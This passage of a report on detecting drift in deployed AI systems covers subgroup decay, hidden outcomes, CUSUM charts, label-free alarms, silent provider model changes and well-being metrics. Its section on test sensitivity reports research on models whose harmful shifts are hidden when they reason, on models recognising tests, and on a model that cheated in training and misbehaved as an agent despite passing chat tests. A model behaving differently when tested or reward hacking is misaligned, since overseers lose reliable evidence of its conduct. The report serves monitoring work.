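An average can also hide a severe decline in a small group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of an algorithm that predicts hospital readmissions with 85 per cent accuracy in one hospital and 83 per cent in another. This small difference could come from a 20-point drop among a tenth of the patients. Their method, SHIFT, first tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has worsened by more than a chosen amount, because of either the mix or the rates. If one has, it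 tests whether a few variables can explain the decline. In their real-world experiments, the results led to targeted repairs that reduced the decline. But SHIFT rules out a variable only if the data contradict it as an explanation, so a small dataset may leave many possible explanations.

### When the change in mix is the drift

Adjusting for changes in the mix of users and cases assumes that the system did not cause those changes. If a system is drawn into riskier uses, the adjustment can hide that shift, which the operator ought to find.

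The insurer's move from contents claims into water damage is an example. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles such changes by comparing failure rates only on the kinds of case that appear in both periods. It attributes the rest of the change in the overall rate to the shifts from the old mix to the shared cases and from the shared cases to the new mix. Here the only shared cases are contents claims, and their lower failure rate reduced the overall rate by 0.5 points. The arrival of water damage claims raised it by 1.4 points, for a net rise of 0.9. An insurer that reported only the change on contents claims would show an improvement, although its overall failure rate had risen.

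The bank could make the same mistake without launching anything new. Suppose customers send 45,000 messages a week all year, of which 9,000 are hard. At launch, the assistant passes 5,000 of the hard ones to staff and answers the other 40,000 itself. After several small changes to the handover threshold, it answers all 45,000. Hard messages now make up 20 per cent of its work, and its failure rate has risen from 2.0 to 3.0 per cent. The standardised rate is still 2.0 per cent. But if staff would have failed on only 4 per cent of the 5,000 messages they no longer see, the change causes 350 extra failures a week.

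To avoid this, the bank should also calculate the failure rate over all customer messages, including those that staff answer. By that measure, failures rise from 2.2 to 3.0 per cent while the mix stays the same. The bank can use a standardised rate to check whether the assistant has become worse at its old work, but not to decide whether customers are worse off.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

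So far, the bank could find out whether any sampled decision had failed. Some decisions prevent anyone from finding out. When a lender refuses an applicant, nobody learns whether he would have repaid. The figures below are invented, and the same 900 of every 1,000 applicants would repay in both years:

| Of every 1,000 applicants | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 600 |
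| Approved and defaulted | 40 | 30 |
| Refused | 200 | 400 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 140 | 330 |

The number of creditworthy people the lender refuses has more than doubled, but the model looks stable in the log because the default rate among approved applicants is 5 per cent in both years.

The lender can detect this by approving a small random share of the applicants the model would refuse. The share who repay should rise from 70 to about 83 per cent. About 140 such loans in each year would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. To run this test, the lender would have to accept around 40 defaults among the first year's loans.

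In medicine, acting on a correct prediction can remove the evidence that it was correct. If a model warns that a patient will develop sepsis and a doctor prevents it with antibiotics, the log contains a warning and no sepsis. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines how to monitor a model in this situation. Using only patients who received standard care leaves out those whose outcomes were altered in response to a prediction, but doctors tend to treat patients with high predicted risk, so the remaining patients are mostly low-risk. The selection also changes over time. One earlier study of a sepsis warning system found that clinicians' use of its alerts depended on their previous experience with them.

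An overall error rate among untreated patients would therefore mix changes in the model with changes in doctors' habits. Feng and colleagues instead compare patients with the same predicted risk, and ask whether, for example, 30 per cent of untreated patients with a 30 per cent prediction still fall ill. This works if either of two assumptions holds:

- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same prediction, the choice of treatment is unrelated to what would happen without it. Doctors may use other information, as long as the analyst has recorded it and adjusts for it.
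- **Time-constant selection bias.** Doctors may use unrecorded information, but the resulting bias stays the same. Suppose 30 per cent of all patients with a given prediction would fall ill without treatment, but only 24 per cent of those whom doctors leave untreated do. If the untreated figure later rises to 34 per cent and the six-point gap is unchanged, the true risk has risen to 40 per cent. The levels are wrong, but the ten-point rise is right.

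The second assumption seems more realistic for doctors, who can see how ill a patient looks. It fails if they start to distrust the model and rely more on their own judgment, which is especially likely when the model is getting worse.

### A CUSUM that allows for each patient's risk

The bank's CUSUM counts failures. The score-based CUSUM that Feng and colleagues propose adds up the differences between what happened and what the baseline led the analyst to expect. In its simplest form, for a yes-or-no outcome, it is

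C_t = max over s of ‖ Σ (y_i − p_i) · z_i ‖, summed over patients s to t

Here y_i is 1 if patient i fell ill and 0 otherwise, p_i is the risk expected if nothing has changed, and z_i is a list of predictors, such as a constant and the model's prediction. The double bars denote the sum of the components' absolute values. The maximum over s is needed because nobody knows when a change began.

A patient with an expected risk of 20 per cent contributes 0.8 to the first component if she falls ill and −0.2 if she doesn't. As long as one in five such patients falls ill, the sum stays close to zero. A run of high-risk patients doesn't raise the sum, because their expected risk is higher. The bank could likewise subtract 0.01 for each easy message and 0.11 for each hard one, so that a change in the mix of messages alone would no longer trigger an alarm.

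The alarm limit also adapts to the patients. A computer simulates many sequences of outcomes for the same patients, assuming that nothing has changed, and sets the limit so that only a chosen share of the sequences crosses it. The procedure keeps re-estimating the baseline and compares each patient's outcome with an estimate made before that outcome was known.

In simulations with a target false alarm rate of 10 per cent, the actual rate was too high when the initial dataset was small and approached the target as the dataset grew. Feng and colleagues then examined three complications.

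After a large change, retraining the model delayed the median alarm by 80 observations compared with a model that stayed fixed. After a smaller change, fewer than half of the runs with retraining produced an alarm, often because the model had recovered before enough evidence had accumulated. A chart without an alarm can therefore mean that the operator has already corrected the drift.

Trust in the model had little effect on detection time when the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients alike. When the change mainly affected high-risk patients, and doctors treated nearly everyone above 50 per cent predicted risk, detection took much longer. The patients whose risk had changed most were receiving treatment, so they were missing from the monitored group.

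The third complication violated the second assumption. In the worst case, doctors began to use unrecorded information just as the model deteriorated, and the chance of detection fell by 30 per cent. Feng and colleagues consider this unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when performance declined. But it seems quite plausible that doctors would notice some bad predictions and gradually adjust.

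They also replayed records from 2,434 patients to monitor a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The fixed model triggered an alarm in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had begun in May. The change coincided with the pandemic, new practices for giving anti-nausea drugs and a different mix of surgical patients, so the alarm did not identify the cause. The chart's limits also allowed a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm.

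A version of the model that retrained every ten observations triggered no alarm. This offers limited reassurance, because monitoring of this version started in October 2020 and its baseline, which began in July 2019, included months after the change had apparently begun.

### Late outcomes and departing users

Feng and colleagues assume that outcomes arrive immediately, but a lender has the least complete outcomes for its newest loans. Suppose that 4 per cent of loans default, spread evenly over two years, so 0.5 per cent default in each quarter. Of the loans made 18 months ago, 3 per cent will have defaulted by now, compared with 0.5 per cent of those made three months ago. If the newest loans were defaulting at twice the usual rate, only 1 per cent would have defaulted so far, and they would still look safer than the loans made 18 months ago.

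The lender should compare loans at the same age. At three months, 1 per cent of the new loans have defaulted, double the 0.5 per cent of earlier loans at that age. This comparison gives early warning only of early defaults, and a change that makes people default in the second year would not appear until then. The lender can shorten the wait by tracking an earlier sign, such as missed payments, but it has to keep checking that missed payments still lead to defaults.

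Some outcomes are missing from the log because the user has left. Suppose three-quarters of the bank's hard messages disappear because the customers who send them give up on the assistant and phone a branch instead. The assistant now answers 36,000 easy messages and 1,000 hard ones. Its recorded failure rate falls from 2.0 to 1.3 per cent because it has driven away the customers it served worst.

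Standardising to the launch mix brings the rate back to 2.0 per cent, but only if the customers who stay resemble those who left. Within each group, the ones who stay are probably those the assistant works for. A better remedy is to choose a random group of customers at launch and follow all of them, even those who stop using the assistant.

Suppose the bank follows 1,000 customers, 150 leave within a year, and 17 of the remaining 850 have an unresolved problem. The rate is 2.0 per cent among those who stayed. Among all 1,000, it is between 1.7 per cent, if none of the leavers has a problem, and 16.7 per cent, if all of them do. The bank cannot narrow that range from the log without making an assumption about the leavers, but it could do so by phoning a random sample of 50 of them.

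### Decisions that shape later cases

A system's decisions can also change the cases it receives later. Suppose the lender trains each new model on repayment records from loans that the previous model approved. If the previous model underestimated a group's risk, some of those loans default and the new model learns from them. But if it overestimated the risk and the lender refused the whole group, there are no repayment records to correct the estimate. Each retraining could, by chance, overestimate the risk of a few more groups enough for the lender to refuse them, and the lender would tend to keep refusing them. The model would then gradually refuse more creditworthy people while the default rate in the log looked steady or improved.

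Monitoring can become part of the same loop. If an operator uses the same outcomes to detect drift and to train the next version of the model, the test is no longer independent of the model. Feng and colleagues therefore keep the records for retraining and monitoring separate. In the nausea example, they used 40 per cent of new cases for retraining and 60 per cent for monitoring.

The strongest evidence about a loop comes from people whom the system doesn't affect. Feng and colleagues mention randomly assigning some patients to care without the model's recommendations, where that is ethical. The bank could assign a random 2 per cent of customers to human staff for a year. If the share of hard messages falls from 10 to 2 per cent among the assistant's customers but stays at 10 per cent among the others, the assistant has changed the mix, and adjusting for that change would hide the harm.

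### Detecting harm without outcomes

Where outcomes are late or missing, an operator might let a second model guess them. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train an error estimator, a model that looks at an input and predicts how badly the main model will do on it. The method has four steps:

1. Train the estimator on past cases with known outcomes.
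2. On further labelled cases, choose a threshold above which the estimator's prediction marks a case as a likely large error. The threshold should catch as many large errors as possible while keeping false marks below a fifth of all marks.
3. In live use, track the share of cases above the threshold, subtracting the share of false marks found in step 2.
4. Apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule to this share instead of the failure rate.

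The estimators predicted the size of an error poorly, typically explaining less than 30 per cent of the variation, but they could still sort most cases into large and small errors. Across thousands of artificial changes in four datasets, the method found 83 per cent of the harmful ones, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. However, Amoukou and colleagues counted a change as harmful if the same test raised an alarm when given the true outcomes, so the 83 per cent measures agreement with a labelled version of the method.

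The method was also tested on US census data, where a model trained on data from one state in 2014 had to predict incomes in other states and later years. It detected 48 per cent of the harmful changes, and 2 per cent of its alarms were false. The test counted any increase in error as harmful, however small, which probably lowered the detection rate. An alarm from this method is fairly trustworthy, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that no harmful change has occurred.

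The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that false marks do not become more common in live use. That assumption held in only about half of the changes tested. Amoukou and colleagues consider this tolerable because the excess was often below one percentage point. But the bank's failure rate rose by one percentage point in total, so an error of that size could produce the whole apparent drift.

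A more basic problem for detecting structural drift is that the estimator uses only the inputs and was trained on the system's old mistakes. In the bank example, an ideal estimator would have learned that easy messages fail 1 per cent of the time and hard ones 11 per cent. When hard messages double, it correctly estimates a failure rate of 3.0 per cent and raises an alarm, although the assistant has not drifted. In the case of hidden drift, it multiplies the new mix by the old rates and gets 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 11, or 1.2 per cent. The true rate is 2.0 per cent and the assistant has become worse at both kinds of message, but the estimator reports a large improvement.

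Updating the estimator without new outcomes doesn't solve this, and it means the estimator can drift too. If the estimator becomes more optimistic while the system gets worse, the two changes can cancel out. That could easily happen if both depend on the same third-party language model or the same outdated database.

Other methods train additional models that agree with the deployed one on old cases, then check whether they disagree with it on new ones. In a comparison by Amoukou and colleagues on health survey data, one such method found 98 per cent of harmful changes, but 60 per cent of its alarms were false. False alarms can occur because the additional models may disagree with the deployed one on unfamiliar cases even when the deployed one is right. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a version that provably detects a decline, but only under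 assumptions about how the cases change.

Label-free alarms are most useful as a reason to collect labels quickly. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticizes recent methods for stopping at the statistical result, with no procedure for responding to it. After an alarm, the bank could double that week's sample of human-checked messages.

Even a few true outcomes remove the need to trust the second model. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine one labelled case with fifteen unlabelled ones at each step. A second model labels all sixteen, and they use the labelled case to correct its average error. The limit on false alarms holds however inaccurate the second model is, although an inaccurate one delays detection. The insurer could similarly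 correct its judge with a monthly human sample.

In a test with gradually worsening images, the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The method combining labelled and unlabelled cases raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method using only labelled cases did so at about 800. A method using no labels raised no alarm during the test. When a small language model answered increasingly hard questions, its error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labelled-only method at about 530, so adding unlabelled cases shortened a delay of about 250 steps by about 30. The tests allowed a 25 per cent risk of a false alarm, far more than most operators would accept, and a stricter limit would lengthen all of these delays.

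## Finding what changed: the model, the provider, the users or the world

The bank's failure rate can rise for reasons that adjusting for case mix can't correct for. The bank may have edited the assistant's instructions, or the company that supplies the underlying model may have changed it. Customers may have started to ask familiar questions in unfamiliar ways. The right answers may have changed, for instance because the bank raised its overdraft fee. The bank has to deal with all of these, but only a change to the instructions or the model satisfies premise 5.

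### Three ways to separate the causes

A fixed-question test repeatedly gives the system the same inputs. Customers do not influence these inputs, so if the answers change by more than chance, the cause is something other than the customers. The test covers only the questions in the set and the parts of the system they pass through. If the bank sends its questions straight to the model, the test will not detect a fault in the customer database.

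Replay runs real inputs from the log through today's system. These inputs are more varied than anything the bank's staff would invent, but replay works best for single decisions. In a conversation, the customer's second message responded to the assistant's original answer and may make no sense after a new one. The bank also has to decide which facts the system sees. If the system looks up today's account balances, the correct answer can differ from the one at launch. If it reuses the stored documents, a fault in the live database stays hidden. The bank should replay a random sample of inputs. Some past failures were bad luck, so a batch of only past failures would appear to improve even if nothing had changed.

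The bank can also keep some customers on the old version. Both groups ask their questions in the same week and under the same rules, so a difference in their failure rates suggests that the version is the cause. Suppose a random 5 per cent of customers stay on the launch version, and staff label 1,000 messages from each group every week. If the failure rates are 2 and 3 per cent, the gap will be nearly three standard errors after four weeks. However, this design misses any change that both versions share. If a system can drift without an update, the old version has to include a saved copy of everything that can accumulate changes, such as memory, thresholds and instructions.

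| What changed | Fixed questions | Replay | Old and new versions side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank installed a new version | Answers change | Answers change | A gap opens |
| The provider altered how it runs both versions | Answers change | Answers change | No gap |
| Customers ask differently | No change | No change | No gap, but both get worse |
| The right answers changed | No change | No change | No gap, but both get worse |

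None of these designs can distinguish a change in customers from a change in the right answers. To do that, the bank can regrade its old answers by today's rules. Suppose it kept 10,000 messages from launch along with the assistant's answers, and then changed one thing at a time:

| Messages | Answers | Rules | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Launch | Launch | 2.0% |
| Launch | Launch | Today's | 2.3% |
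| Launch | Today's | Today's | 2.8% |
| Today's | Today's | Today's | 3.0% |

In this invented case, new rules account for 0.3 points of the rise, the system for 0.5 and the customers for 0.2. As with Kitagawa's formula, taking the three factors in a different order could give somewhat different shares.

Using the same messages twice also makes the comparison more precise, because only messages whose result changed affect it. If, out of 10,000 messages, 150 answers went from right to wrong and 100 from wrong to right, the net loss of 50 is about three standard errors. With 1,000 messages and the same proportions, the net loss would be 5, or only one standard error.

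### Changed behaviour and lost ability

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported an early and influential fixed-question test comparing the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one task, the models were told to think step by step and decide whether a number was prime, using 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. GPT-4 improved on other tasks.

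The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. The prime test supports them. In June, GPT-4 called about 99 per cent of the numbers composite, and a model that always gives the same answer would score 50 per cent on a balanced set. It had stopped writing out the steps, which shrank its average reply from 638 characters to 4. Without the instruction to reason, even the March version had scored only 59.6 per cent. Much of the drop therefore came from GPT-4 no longer following that instruction, and the test doesn't show whether a different prompt would have restored its accuracy.

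The result also depends on which numbers are in the test. The June version was right about 2 per cent of the time on primes and almost always on composites. A test containing only one kind of number would have shown either a collapse in accuracy or a nearly perfect score.

An operator looking for structural drift only needs to find that the model's behaviour has changed, since a wrong answer is just as bad for the customer if the model was capable of giving the right one. Whether the model has lost an ability matters when choosing a repair. If it has only stopped following an instruction, rewording the instruction may help, but if it has lost the ability, the operator needs a different model.

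### The same model a year later

Version drift is a change in how a model behaves while its name stays the same. Product drift is the replacement or retirement of the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, November 2026), a single-author preprint, defines version drift more narrowly, as a change in how the provider runs the same model, such as new safety filters or default settings. If the provider silently swaps the model behind a name, the preprint counts that as product drift. Outsiders usually can't tell the two apart from the model's answers alone.

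Facchini built an artificial investment fund in which a language model reads a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decides whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same and the founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The profiles used 36 names from six origin groups. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were not (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each run tested all 216 combinations of name and university 25 times. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total.

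Only one of the four original models, OpenAI's gpt-4.1, was still available under its old name a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts. Founders from elite universities received €16,950 more on average than other founders in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026, a fall from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amounts. An advantage of 0.30 standard deviations for French names over White American names disappeared.

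The evidence for these individual changes is weaker than the number of calls suggests. The drop in the elite premium is statistically significant if every call counts as independent, but not if the 36 names are the units of analysis. The same is true of the French names. A joint comparison of all nine effects remains significant under the stricter test (p = 0.005), so the overall pattern seems to have changed, although no single effect clearly did. A repeat five weeks later gave an elite premium of 0.38, so the one-year change was about ten times as large as the change over those weeks.

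The 2025 responses did not include the name of the model that produced them, and no billing record for gpt-4.1 survives from that month. The comparison therefore assumes that the stored code called the right model.

### Retired models and short notice

Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 on 14 May 2026 from the service Facchini used. Mistral retired mistral-large-2411 on 31 May, and Google shut down gemini-2.0-flash on 1 June. None of these three models was audited a second time under its old name. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down gpt-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

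All the successor models still favoured elite founders, but not in the same way. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor did so 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the elite advantage in the amount received fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who tracked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported a large improvement. The comparison covers a full year, so it can't separate the effect of the new model from the effect of changes in how the host ran it.

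Facchini avoided that problem for OpenAI by testing gpt-4.1 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same day. This works like a held-back version, except that the inputs are artificial. The successor's elite premium was almost twice as large in euros, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

An operator that rents a model can hold back the old version only while the provider keeps running it. Facchini's review of public documents found these notice periods for generally available models:

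| Provider or host | Stated notice | What happened to the audited model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still available |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for doing so here. No contract in the review guaranteed a stable model. Notices cover only the retirement of a model. OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model, but it gives no dates for these changes. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Google disclosed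 this in a changelog but not in the model's responses, so software that called the old name would have kept running with no indication of the switch.

The bank should therefore run its fixed questions on the replacement model as soon as it hears that the current one will be retired, while it can still test both on the same day. It also needs to test regularly, because some changes come without notice.

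### Daily tests and sudden steps

A yearly audit can't show whether a change was gradual or sudden. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, tested five chatbot set-ups twice a day for 30 days, from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The chatbots made 16,500 judgments, scoring the long-term effects of 40 actions by the last four US administrations, on a scale from −5 to +5, and of 15 hypothetical reforms.

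Two runs on the same day typically differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points for the presidential actions. On consecutive days the difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger, probably because the order of the questions changed. For most set-ups, waiting 25 days instead of one added only 0.06 to 0.14 points. This slow drift is small compared with the random variation.

The larger changes were sudden. On 27 September, Mistral moved the test account to a new version of its chat service. Average confidence in the presidential scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and the comments became about three times as long. The main sign visible to users was a renamed option. On six other days, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different training cutoff date, and its answers changed on the same days.

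Claude Opus 5 gave unusually neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor came out, then returned to normal on the release day. Vasilyev ran it at two effort levels, and the answers changed at both levels at the same time, which suggests the cause was in the service they shared. The model's description of itself did not change, and nothing in Anthropic's published instructions for it explains the episode.

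Mistral's results also show how a single step can look like gradual drift. The average difference between its scores on two days rose steadily with the time between them, from 0.67 points for consecutive days to about 1.0. Days further apart are more likely to fall on opposite sides of the step on 27 September, so averaging over pairs of days made the step look like a gradual change. An analyst should plot the daily values in order and check for a jump before reporting gradual drift.

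The test repeated the same questions, but these chatbots could search the web, so the information available to them could change. News probably had little effect on their judgments of actions taken months or years earlier. For the bank's assistant, a changed web page could easily alter an answer even if the model stayed the same.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) examined more than 1,000 turns from longer conversations with ChatGPT-5 and ChatGPT-4o, looking for replies that encourage delusions or escalate a conversation. According to Kaplan's summary, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between two tests of ChatGPT-5 run two months apart. Both tests used the same model name, which OpenAI can assign to an updated version. Kaplan adds that the study doesn't report the smallest change it could reliably measure.

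Kirgis and colleagues also found differences between the chat service and the API, the interface through which other software calls a model. An operator that tests through the API can therefore miss a change in the chat service, or report one that chat users never encounter.

### Faults that users noticed first

Anthropic had such a gap between its tests and its service in 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that ran its Claude models. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 25 August, a faulty setting began inserting stray text into some replies, such as Thai characters in answers to English questions. An update deployed at about the same time triggered a fault that sometimes discarded the most likely next word.

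Users began to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, as the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

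The routing error shows why an average can miss a serious problem. It initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. If misrouted requests had failed 22 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent, the overall failure rate would have risen by only 0.16 points, which the bank's CUSUM would typically take more than a year to detect. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 per cent of requests, which would have raised the rate by 3.2 points. Some users were also affected more than others, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. Counting the users who had several failures in a row might therefore have revealed the fault earlier than tracking the average.

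Anthropic already tried updates on small groups before releasing them widely. It responded to the faults by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on the live service. Even a well-designed test can't reveal a routing error if it runs on a separate, correctly configured server.

Similar problems appeared in spring 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* traces the first change to 4 March, when the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. On 26 March, Anthropic released an update that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it cleared the reasoning at every turn. As Willison (2026) notes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, this made Claude seem forgetful,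 although the fault was in the software around the model. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse.

By 20 April, Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three. It had been investigating complaints since early March, but says that neither its own use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. According to InfoQ (2026), this was because employees used different builds from customers, the memory fault appeared only in resumed sessions, and the evaluations were too narrow to detect the 3 per cent drop in quality caused by the new instruction. The API was unaffected, so fixed questions sent through it would not have revealed the problems. Meanwhile, some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reports that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

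One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session log files containing 234,760 tool calls, the actions Claude takes through other software. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ cautions that Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in her audit, although the symptoms match closely. She could not tell from the logs alone whether the model, its settings or the surrounding software had changed.

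### How small a shift a test can detect

A fixed-question test that finds no change means little unless the operator knows what it could have detected. Kaplan, in a single-author preprint from October 2026, measured the noise in such a test by putting every question to the same model twice, so that any difference had to be noise. For the questions on self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, which is what chance would produce.

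He then created drift of known strength. He trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of harmful answers from none to all. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers, measuring how often it declined resources or influence that it didn't need. The table gives the change in that share, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
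|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

When the model reasoned before it answered, the test showed no clear shift until 90 per cent of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning switched off, the copy trained on 75 per cent harmful answers had shifted by 30 points, and readings of its internal activity had moved most of the way towards those of the fully harmful copy. Even a short burst of reasoning hid most of the shift: in a separate run at 75 per cent, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced it from 21 points to 5.

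At 75 per cent harmful training, Kaplan found harmful reasoning followed by a good answer in only 6 of 349 replies, so the model did not appear to be hiding bad intentions. He suggests that reasoning may allow the original safety training to take effect again. Alternatively, the harmful training may have mainly affected direct answers, since it contained no reasoning. Part of the effect may also arise because reasoning brings every copy close to a perfect score, which leaves less room for differences.

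With 30 questions, the test could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points when reasoning was on. When reasoning was off, the answers varied more, so the test could reliably detect only shifts of 6.5 points or more. Differences between servers could add as much as 3 points, so an operator that wants to detect small shifts should run both versions on the same server.

Kaplan tested deliberate training of two small models, not updates by a provider, so the hidden shift may differ in size in commercial systems. Still, operators shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money, as Anthropic did when it lowered the default reasoning setting in Claude Code, and this could expose any shift that reasoning was hiding. The bank should test its assistant both in the setting customers use and with reasoning off.

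### Recognisable and ageing questions

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Kaplan asked two language models to rate how test-like his questions looked, and both gave an average of 6 out of 7. Among the self-interest questions, answers to the most test-like ones shifted no more or less than answers to the others. This is some reassurance about accidental drift, but it is little evidence about a model that hides a change on purpose. Kaplan also cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat during training. After further safety training, it looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks as an agent.

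Replayed customer messages should be harder for the model to recognise as tests if the bank removes obvious signs, such as old dates and identical account numbers. They also reflect what customers ask for, so they are useful even if the model never behaves differently in tests.

Any fixed set of test questions becomes less useful with age. Customers ask about products that didn't exist when the bank wrote the questions, and some of the correct answers change. If the questions become public, a later model may have been trained on them. The set can also become so easy that the assistant answers nearly everything correctly. It can then show little further improvement, and it may contain too few difficult questions to reveal a decline.

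Replacing the whole set would break the comparison with earlier results. The bank can instead run the old and new sets together for a quarter. If the assistant fails 3.1 per cent of the old questions and 4.0 per cent of the new ones, the difference is not evidence of drift, because the same assistant answered both. If it fails 4.4 per cent of the new questions in the next quarter, the bank should compare that with the 4.0 per cent. A small, private core of questions should stay unchanged for as long as their answers remain valid. The bank should also store the exact prompts and scoring rules, since Facchini could rule out a changed prompt only because the files from 2025 had survived.

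### Why the log and the test need each other

A fixed-question test can show that the assistant has changed without showing that any customer is worse off. For example, the assistant may start to phrase its refusals more bluntly, or fail on a question that customers ask once a year. The log records which questions customers ask and how often, so test results can be weighted by how often each question comes up. The log also covers failures that nobody thought to test for, including those that appear only after an hour's pause or on one group of servers.

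The bank can't tell from the log alone why the failure rate rose, because the customers, the rules and the system can all change in the same week. After an alarm, it should first run its fixed questions through the live service, then replay a random sample of launch messages. If neither test shows a change, it should look for new kinds of question or outdated rules before blaming the model. But if the failures cluster in resumed sessions and the tests don't include any, they can't rule out a change in how the system handles those sessions. The bank then needs to reproduce them and add them to the tests.

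A test can also reveal a problem before the sampled messages do. If an unannounced update makes the assistant worse at handling disputed payments, a test set with 500 questions about them may show this within a day, while a random weekly sample of 1,000 messages might contain only a few dozen such questions. Staff can then label more payment disputes from the log to check whether customers are getting the same bad answers.

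## Repeated underperformance on well-being metrics

The bank's staff can look up whether the assistant gave a customer the right balance. But many people now ask general-purpose chatbots whether to leave a partner or how to cope with a death. There is no record of the right answer to check these replies against, and a reply that follows every written rule may still leave someone worse off. For such systems, meeting premise 6, that the metric tracks what people care about, requires a well-being metric, which measures how people fare rather than how much they use a system or how well they rate it.

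### Questionnaires, signs of harm and ratings

Suppose a company offers an AI assistant for personal advice and wants to know whether its users are doing worse than a year ago. The most direct method is to give them a validated questionnaire, a fixed set of questions whose scores researchers have checked against independent evidence such as clinical interviews. On the World Health Organization's WHO-5, for instance, people rate how often in the past two weeks they have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in daily life, and their answers are converted to a score from 0 to 100.

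The company can also search its logs for signs of harm, such as users mentioning suicide or saying they regret following the assistant's advice. This covers far more people, but it depends on what they happen to type. Ratings and engagement (thumbs-up buttons, minutes of use, renewed subscriptions) are the easiest figures to collect, but they don't measure well-being.

| Measure | What it can show over time | What it can miss |
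|---|---|---|
| Validated questionnaire | Whether the same people feel better or worse than before | People who stop answering, and whether the system is the cause |
| Signs of harm in logs | Whether troubling conversations become more common | Harm that users don't notice or never mention |
| Ratings and engagement | Whether people like the system and keep using it | Whether it does them any good |

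The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports engagement figures that could easily be mistaken for well-being figures, but none of them describes how the teenagers felt. According to OpenAI, teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours at a stretch. When a reminder to take a break appeared, nearly half took one or ended the chat within five minutes. However, a low average can still include a small group of very heavy users, and some of those chats would have ended within five minutes without the reminder.

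On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published tests of ChatGPT's teen version using more than a dozen accounts. In these tests, the service often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls became active. Minutes of use could be the same whether or not the alerts worked.

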